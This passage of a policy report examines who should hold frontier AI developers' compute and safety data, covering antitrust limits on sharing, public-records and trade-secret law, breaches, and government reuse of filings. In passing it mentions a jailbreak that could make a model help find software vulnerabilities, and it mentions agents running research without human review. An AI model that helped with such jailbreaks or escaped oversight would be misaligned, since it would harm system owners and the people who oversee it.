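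A single disclosure can be enough to breach EU competition law. If one developer's chief executive emails another that the next model will be delayed from March to September, the European Commission presumes that the recipient will take account of the news, unless the recipient publicly distances itself or reports the email. American law requires an agreement, so an unsolicited email would be weaker evidence in the United States.

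Public statements are safer but still carry some risk. Under the guidelines, a genuinely public announcement does not normally amount to collusion, but it might if competitors answered with announcements of their own and so reached a common understanding. Amodei's September essay, which several rivals publicly endorsed the same day, comes close to that description. It probably does not amount to collusion, because the reported replies set no release date or compute limit.

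Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that these rules apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €2 billion for showing its data to a rival, compared with at most €600 million under the AI Act for refusing to show it to the Commission.

### Threat data and the 2014 statement

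Antitrust law is more permissive when companies warn each other about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covered technical details, such as the signatures defenders use to recognise an attack. It did not cover prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

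Newly discovered jailbreaks and most of the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange resemble the technical data in the statement. A list of accounts that someone may be using to copy a model is more doubtful, because it identifies customers. ICLE cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully share about such copying. The statement does not cover compute plans or release dates.

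Congress gave stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain safety research shared between developers, but recommends writing AI into the law to remove the doubt. The act does not permit exchanges of cost information, customer lists or "future competitive planning", so even a generous reading would not cover a developer's plans for its next model. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, so a company would be wise to check that it is still in force before building a permanent exchange on it.

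### The request for an exemption

Amodei wrote in his plan for slowing AI development that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Later requests were apparently broader. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

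FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the most hostile reply, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to keep newcomers out. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and contained no exception for AI.

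The Justice Department's current antitrust chief and a former one were more encouraging about cooperation. Stanley Woodward, the current chief, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for a meeting by mid-September. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and said the company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

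The two sides were partly discussing different things. Kanter and Lehane defended conversations about safety, which are probably lawful if the companies keep to technical matters. Neither said that rivals may agree on how fast to develop their products.

Woodward also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance, which suggests the department had not issued any. An updated statement would be most useful for evaluations of unreleased models, which are more sensitive than jailbreaks but reveal less to rivals than compute plans do.

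### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed the essay, and that customers would get less for their money as a result.

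The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. American law lets a company follow a rival's public lead if it decides independently, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies exchanged release dates or compute plans, so developers have a good reason not to exchange them.

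In November the judge in the AI antitrust class action refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). SpaceXAI had hoped to take its part of the dispute to arbitration, as Koenig reported in October. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

The companies are also being sued to make them stop. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four nonprofits asked a California state court in November to bar five developers from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would slow all five without any agreement among them, and so without an antitrust problem. The subscribers told the court that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI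 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### Arguments for and against a narrow exemption

Felstead argues that uncertainty deters useful cooperation even if most of it is lawful. His example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. He suggests that fear of the regulators may explain this, but each company also had an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival its next product.

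His argument is stronger for a coordinated pause in development. Holland & Knight also warn that a court could see a pause as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. Good motives might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

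The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research, but it would not help much because it does not cover agreements that restrict output, or exchanges of data on costs and sales that the research does not need. The act ensures that courts judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture has notified the authorities, the act also limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, rather than the triple damages available in an ordinary antitrust case.

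Felstead would amend the act to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce risk, respond to specific dangers, expire after a set time and are open to review. Hua and Belfield make a related case in Europe, but they rely on an existing exemption in the EU treaty. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. Hua and Belfield conclude that developers can usually make cooperation lawful by structuring it carefully. A joint set of safety tests could meet the treaty's conditions, but a standing exchange of release dates probably could not, because developers can run the tests without it.

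Opponents reply that companies would use an exemption for more than safety. The companies would talk in private, and customers who suspected collusion could no longer sue over it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies would be writing the rules for everyone else. Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

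One such procedure is the business review, in which companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. This would suit joint testing well, but the department's answer does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Customers brought the September lawsuit, so a favorable answer could not have prevented it. Only Congress can give developers full protection from such a suit.

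An antitrust exemption that lets developers pause together need not let them exchange data, because embedded evaluators or auditors can check compliance. Congress could therefore protect a temporary pause that responds to a specific danger without changing the ordinary rules on information exchange. A broader exemption for discussing compute plans and launch dates would give developers information that they do not need for safety and could easily use to avoid competing.

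### When the government receives the data

When a statute requires a developer to file its compute figures, filing them is not an agreement with its rivals, so it does not break section 1 of the Sherman Act. The agency that receives the filings can compare all the companies' plans without any company seeing another's. If the agency then sets a legal limit on compute, developers can obey it without having negotiated it among themselves.

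Developers would get much less protection from an official who merely encouraged them to talk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Developers that exchanged launch dates at a meeting hosted by the Commerce Department would likewise need a statute authorising the exchange to claim immunity.

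A government can also weaken competition by passing companies' data back to them, even if nobody breaks the law. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that customers would shop around. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year and concluded that the published figures had helped the sellers to compete less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because concrete is a much simpler product than an AI model and the sellers were local.

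A reporting law should explicitly bar the agency from circulating current figures under the companies' names, because competition law may not address the problem afterwards. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues already keeps compute and usage figures with the government. Companies would still have to be careful with the risk reports they exchanged. Under the EU's guidelines, a legal duty to share information does not excuse sharing more than the law requires, so a developer that attached its launch schedule to an incident report could be breaking competition law.

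## Whether government can keep the data secret and use it only as promised

A developer that files its figures under a reporting law avoids most of the antitrust risk, but it has to trust the government with them. Someone might steal them or obtain them through a public records request. Officials might collect them for one purpose and use them for another. The US government also buys AI, owns part of a chipmaker and uses AI models in its armed forces, so it has its own interest in what the figures show.

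### Public records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a US federal agency for a record, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained "from a person", which includes a company. Most of the litigation has been about what "confidential" means. From 1974, courts asked whether disclosure would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

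In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set an easier test for withholding information that companies volunteer. A campaign group had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports that the nuclear operators' institute had given the commission on condition that they stay private. The court held that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The group objected that the commission could have demanded the reports, and that agencies and companies could now keep information secret by making reporting voluntary. The court replied that the act does not require an agency to use its compulsory powers. The same objection applies to CAISI's testing agreements, under which developers volunteer material that a law could require.

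In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of substantial harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much food-stamp money each store took in, and a trial judge had ordered the department to release the figures because the harm to the stores would be too small. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so an agency that collects compute figures should give one in writing.

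A training compute total that OpenAI has never published would almost certainly pass this test, but the totals IBM has published for Granite models would not.

Exemption 4 protects CAISI's own test scores less clearly, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from a company. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks, partly because the Fed had generated that information itself. A reporting law could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting test results on unreleased models, since another exemption covers records that a separate statute protects.

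Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold data but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and similar business data without legal authority. Offenders must be removed from their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. Prosecutions have been very rare, but a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its data, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Agencies must generally warn the company first so that it has time to sue.

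Developers therefore have little to fear from records requests. A dispute in autumn 2026 suggests that the public has more reason to complain. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for documents on the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a first batch of 132 pages was almost entirely redacted. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

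Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small news site, describes the government's index of those records. It says that 28 of them identify "trusted partners", the organisations that the government has cleared to use a model before its release. The government withheld these 28 records partly under Exemption 4, because it had derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the office for national security purposes. So the White House already had one of the most commercially sensitive kinds of deployment data, although no American statute requires developers to file it.

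### Theft and leaks

Hackers can steal government data even when the law requires agencies to keep it secret. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, found that intruders had copied personnel files on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million. US officials linked the intruders to China. The agency's inspector general had criticised its security for years, and in November 2014 had recommended that it consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but the agency kept them running.

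Government has also failed to keep company data secret. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings reports before publication. The commission later alleged that traders had used the reports to make at least $4.1 million. AI developers' filings would be similarly valuable, because a thief who knew that a launch was six months late could bet against the developer's suppliers.

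In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that AI developers notify it of their training plans by email. The year before, hackers linked to China had read the email of Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, by forging logins with a Microsoft key. A government review board blamed Microsoft for avoidable security failures.

Insiders can also leak data. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, copied the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans and gave them to journalists. He did so despite some of the strictest secrecy rules in American law. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024.

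Developers have also had secrets stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported a year later that the company had told its staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. This record makes it hard to argue that a developer's figures are much safer with the developer than with an agency.

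But filing the figures creates a second copy and puts several companies' data in one place. Suppose five developers and the agency each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, and the breaches are independent.

| | Without filing | With filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer's figures leak | 5% | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8% |
| Chance that a thief gets all five developers' figures | 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003% | About 5% |

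Filing compute reports with the agency roughly doubles the risk to each company and makes it realistic for a thief to steal all five companies' figures at once. An independent institute that held the same figures would create the same problem. A thief would still get less from the agency than from a developer, because compute reports contain no source code or model weights.

The agency can limit the damage by keeping less data. It could inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's premises, as the EU leaves the full technical file with the developer until an official needs it. It could delete the start date and chip count of a run once the model is on sale. For the data it keeps, it could use the more secure systems that some testers already have. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

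### A new use for old data

An agency can keep a company's data secret and still harm the company by using it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned the health and safety studies that pesticide makers must submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies. When a competitor applied to sell a similar product, the agency could use Monsanto's data to assess the application, which saved the competitor from repeating the work.

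The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it uses or discloses them. Whether Monsanto was owed compensation depended on when it had submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, companies had a legal promise that the agency would not use their trade secrets for a rival's application without permission, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that promise. Companies that submitted data before 1972 had no such promise, and the Court said that the Trade Secrets Act did not amount to one. From 1978, the law set out how the agency would use companies' data, so those that applied anyway accepted the terms.

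Before filing any data, a frontier developer would therefore need the statute to limit how the government could use it. Even then, if the government broke that limit, the developer might be able to recover only money, and the value of a launch date or a training method is hard to prove.

An official who uses one developer's data to assess another could also reveal that data by accident. Suppose developer A reports that it reached a certain test score with 1 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer B reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the same score, and an official asks why B needed so much. The official has not mentioned A, but B now has reason to think that a method that uses less compute exists.

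In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ordered a company to give the Federal Trade Commission its file copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. The commission wanted them for an investigation of the company's acquisitions. The bureau had assured companies that nobody would use their answers for taxation, investigation or regulation, but the statute protected only the copies the bureau held. In 1962 Congress extended the protection to copies that companies keep.

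An AI reporting law could easily have the same gap. Subscribers are suing four developers over an alleged slowdown, and their lawyers would have good reason to ask for copies of any quarterly compute reports. Congress could protect those copies, as it did for the census, while leaving the developer's ordinary business records open to the court. If those records were protected too, a company could hide evidence of a cartel by including it in a government form.

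### Data collected only for statistics

American law strictly limits how agencies may use data they collect for statistics. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, an agency that collects data under a promise to use them only for statistics must keep that promise. It may describe or analyse groups of companies, but may not use a company's answers to regulate, investigate or penalise that company. It also may not disclose those answers in identifiable form without the company's informed consent, even in response to a records request. An official who knowingly breaks the rule risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

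Statistical agencies also have to check that a published total does not reveal a company's answer. In one common test, the agency subtracts the second-largest company's figure from the total, as that company could do itself, to get an upper limit on the largest company's figure. If that limit is within, say, 15% of the largest company's true figure, the agency withholds the total.

The five hypothetical developers have 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of their combined training compute. If the agency published the total, the second-largest could subtract its own 25% and learn only that the leader has at most 75%, more than twice its actual share, so the agency can publish. If the shares were 70%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the same subtraction would give a limit of 80%, only 14% too high, and the agency would withhold the total. The test allows the first total to be published even though it would have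 fallen outside the antitrust agencies' old safety zone. But the test assumes that companies know nothing else about one another, and developers can also look at satellite estimates of their rivals' data centres.

Because the law is so strict, the government can use the data to measure the industry but not to respond to a dangerous company. If one developer's answers showed that its agents were running research with no human oversight, the statistical agency could include those answers in an industry average but could not warn a regulator. A government that wants to use the data for both purposes has to collect them under a law that permits both, or collect them separately for each purpose.

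Congress can also withdraw a promise of confidentiality. During the Second World War it allowed the Census Bureau to share its records for the war effort, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found the evidence more than 60 years later.

Officials can also stretch an existing exception to confidentiality rules. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities under an exception for criminal investigations. By the time a federal judge found in November that the transfers were probably unlawful, the agency had sent about 47,000 addresses. Even if a court forbids further use of such data, officials will still know what they have read.

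### A customer with interests of its own

Governments have commercial reasons to look at developers' figures. A purchasing officer who knew that a developer had many idle chips could insist on a discount. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, so it could also use figures on developers' chip orders to judge how that investment was likely to do.

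The military is a large customer. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

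After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Such a designation lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August Judge Rita Lin in California rejected one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

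On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think that openly enforcing restrictions was the kind of risk the statute covered. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

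The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, and the Pentagon did not need a reporting law to pursue it. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. A safety filing would describe such restrictions in much more detail. Without a limit on how filings are used, a company could give one department a frank account of its model's safeguards, and another department could use it as evidence that the company is an unreliable supplier.

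### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June used a different power. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. The company switched the models off for everyone.

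Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to help find software vulnerabilities. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Officials evidently had some information about the model's weaknesses, but it is not publicly known where they got it or whether Anthropic supplied any of it.

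This case is relevant to choosing a government holder, because under the 2024 Commerce proposal the bureau that administers export controls would also have collected developers' reports. If that bureau received a developer's red-team results, a bad result could lead to an export order. The public might want that if the flaw were serious, but the possibility would make developers word their reports even more cautiously.

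### Approval of early customers

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations could try their strongest cybersecurity models early. By July 2026 they needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and outsiders as confused about the programme.

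This is the 2026 dispute in which the government most clearly used developers' data. It received customer lists and derived its own list of approved partners from them. Security is a plausible reason, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands. But approval is also valuable. If the government cleared one bank in July and its competitor in September, the first bank would have two extra months to find flaws in its own systems.

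Outsiders cannot tell whether officials used the lists only as they had promised, because the terms are secret. Protect Democracy fears favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points out that the administration has retaliated against an AI company before. The published records contain no evidence that officials favoured a customer for political or financial reasons, but the government has withheld records that might contain some.

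### Control of the testing centre

The White House has tightened its control over CAISI, the federal body that knows the most about unreleased models. In April 2026 it forced out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months.

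In June, administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out that month's executive order. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

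The rules that developers face in government testing are secret too. The administration finished its voluntary framework by the beginning of August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a White House spokesperson said the government does not have to publish something just because it is unclassified.

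Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but the government has much less reason to hide the list of participating companies, the legal authority for the reviews or the rules on what officials may do with the results. Participating developers presumably know some of the terms, but their customers and investors do not.

A government that receives data on a model can also try to stop other bodies from checking it. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of a Politico story, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1.

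| Episode in 2026 | Power the government used | Part played by data it held |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Procurement law | Small: the dispute concerned contract terms |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Export controls | Information about a jailbreak, from an unknown source |
| Approval of early customers | A framework it calls voluntary | Large: developers' customer lists |
| Removal of CAISI's director | Control over appointments | None known |
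| End of CAISI's public reports | Control over its own staff | Test results that it stopped publishing |

In two of these episodes, the government could have done the same thing without holding any figures from developers, so refusing to report to it would give a company little protection from a hostile administration. But officials who know more about a company's customers and safeguards can apply pressure more precisely.

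### What constrains an agency

Those who want government to hold the data reply that a private holder would escape most of the checks that apply to officials. Anthropic could sue over retaliation because the First Amendment restrains the government. If a private institute punished a developer for criticising it, the developer would have no First Amendment claim and would need other grounds to sue, such as breach of contract.

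Public records law also covers government agencies more fully than private bodies. The Office of the National Cyber Director released no documents, but it had to list them and give its reasons for withholding them, and a judge can review those reasons. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data held by a federally funded private body were not agency records, because the government had never obtained them. A private institute could therefore keep compute figures secret without even having to list its records, unless Congress wrote a disclosure duty into its charter.

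Inspectors general can examine an agency from inside, and Congress can summon its head and cut its budget. The inspector general at the Office of Personnel Management saw the danger before the scale of the theft was known, but he could only recommend action. Inspectors are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI's reports had stopped, but the centre had not resumed them by early November.

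These checks are real but slow. Judge Lin ruled about five months after the designation. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, which is too short for most lawsuits to achieve anything. Courts also tend to defer to officials who cite national security, and the government could cite it for almost any figure from a frontier developer.

Congress could make the checks faster by setting more of the rules in advance. A reporting law could keep the data in an office that neither buys AI nor administers export controls, and list the permitted uses. It could also require the office to log each time another agency sees a company's figures and to tell the company within a week, except in an emergency that a judge has reviewed. A developer could then complain about a specific breach early enough for the complaint to make a difference.

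Legal limits on what the office may do with the data would be more secure than legal protection for the person who runs it. Congress could give the head of the office a fixed term, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal by the president.

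## Which holder suits which purpose

A law that limits how officials may reuse data must specify what the data are for. Proposals to collect data from frontier developers mostly serve six purposes: deciding which models need scrutiny, responding to a dangerous capability, tracking the automation of AI research, verifying a limit on development, planning for power and defence, and measuring economic effects. An official who may have to stop a model this week needs the company's name and detailed test results, while an economist can work with year-old totals.

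| Purpose | Data needed | Precision | Freshness | Company names? | Who must be able to act | Best holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models need scrutiny | Whether a run will pass a threshold | Yes or no, except near the threshold | Before training | Yes | Regulator that can require tests | Regulator |
| Responding to a dangerous capability | Test results, transcripts, who has access | Full detail | Hours or days | Yes, but not for those fixing the weakness | Developer, regulator, owners of systems at risk | Regulator, which passes on extracts |
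| Watching AI research automation | Share of research compute that agents direct; share of their work that people review | A few percentage points | Quarterly, with prompt notice of large changes | Yes | Regulator | Regulator, after a verifier's check |
| Verifying a limit on development | Total compute, chips, job logs | Enough to settle whether the developer complied | Almost continuous | Yes | Verifier that can inspect; regulator that can punish | Verifier, which reports the result |
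| Planning for power and defence | Location, power and chips at each site; planned growth | About 10% | Yearly, looking several years ahead | For sites, not models | Grid operators, energy and defence officials | Energy and defence agencies |
| Measuring economic effects | Use by industry, region and size of business | Rounded totals | Quarterly or yearly | No | Nobody has to act against a company | Statistical agency |

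### The disputed entries

The first purpose requires more or less data depending on how much power the regulator has. If the regulator only picks models for testing, the developer of the imaginary 3 × 10^26 FLOP run need only say whether it crossed the American thresholds, since it used three times as much compute as they specify. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is harder to classify, because a small change in what counts as training compute could put it on either side. The regulator could ask for an exact total only from developers whose runs are within a factor of two of the threshold.

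*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a notification requirement might become stricter over time. Developers would first tell the government about a planned run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it, and eventually they might need approval to start. Belfield expects the risk assessment to add little burden because developers already plan such runs carefully. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for approval would be expensive for a developer with 100,000 idle chips.

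The dispute over reports of dangerous capabilities is about who else should see them. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can break into the software that controls water plants. The regulator needs the developer's name because it may have to restrict the model. The software maker needs to know about the flaw so that it can write a fix, but not which model found it, how well the model scored or when it will go on sale. An independent clearing house could also send out limited extracts like this, but it would have to call the regulator whenever a developer refused to cooperate.

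An independent holder is better suited to keep the data on research automation, because they are very useful to rivals and rarely call for immediate action. But it would have no agreed standard for deciding which figures were alarming enough to pass on, so the regulator should see the share of research automated at each company every quarter, once a verifier has checked the figures. The job logs and research methods can stay with the developer. Reports less frequent than quarterly would probably be too slow to be useful. Anthropic's measure of the share of its research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and an annual report could have missed the whole rise.

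Whoever verifies a limit has to examine job logs often enough to notice an undeclared run, and will learn start dates and chip counts in the process. The regulator normally needs to know only whether the developer complied. If the developer did not, the regulator needs enough of the logs to prove the violation, so the law should let the regulator obtain them from the verifier. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies instead. That would avoid arguments over what a verifier must hand over, but it would give the government regular access to the most revealing records.

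Energy and defence planners need to know where the large clusters are, but not what runs on them. Grid operators need each site's expected load years ahead, because new transmission lines can take a decade to build. Defence planners care more about how many chips there are and who controls them.

Measuring economic effects is the only purpose that needs no names. Business surveys can supply much of the data, though they miss employees who use AI without telling their employer. Developers could help fill that gap with counts of use by region and type of customer, but the statistical agency would then have to publish totals based on very few companies.

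### When a total gives a company away

The subtraction test that statistical agencies use to decide whether a total is safe to publish is called the p-percent rule. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting confidential statistics, gives the formula. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

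The left side is the combined contribution of every company except the two largest. If the second-largest company subtracted its own figure from the published total to estimate the largest company's figure, its estimate would be too high by this amount. With p = 15, the agency publishes the total only if that estimate would be at least 15% too high.

| Reports | Remainder after the two largest | 15% of the largest | Result |
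|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 40, 5 | 5 | 8.25 | Withhold |
| 35, 25, 20, 12, 8 | 40 | 5.25 | Publish |

In the first case, the company that reported 40 would subtract it from 100 and get 60, only 9% above the leader's true figure of 55.

A simple cap on the largest company's share of a total can still let another company estimate that company's figure. SDCTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest companies have 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes a rule that no company may exceed 90%, yet the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first company's to within 2%.

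*Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions* (O'Malley and Ernst, 2007) discusses a more general version of the test, which allows for how well companies can already estimate each other's figures from other sources. Suppose five developers report 45, 30, 12, 8 and 5. The three smallest sum to 25, so the total easily passes the ordinary test. But if the second-largest developer can already estimate each of those three to within 20%, perhaps from satellite images of their data centres, it knows their sum to within 5 and can use the published total to work out the leader's figure to within 5 as well. The rule requires a margin of at least 6.75, so the agency should withhold the total.

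Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal a company's figure when compared. If an agency publishes 100 for all five developers and 92 for the four with defence contracts, anyone can work out that the fifth has 8. The agency would have to withhold the 92 as well. It would face the same problem if a sixth developer joined and the others' figures had barely changed. SDCTools warns that a company that expects its data to be exposed may refuse to answer the next survey or answer it inaccurately.

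An agency could therefore often publish one yearly compute total for the frontier developers, but seldom a detailed breakdown. SDCTools also states that agencies must keep p secret. A rival who knew that p was 15 would learn from a withheld total that the smaller companies' combined figure was less than 15% of the leader's.

### Divided custody

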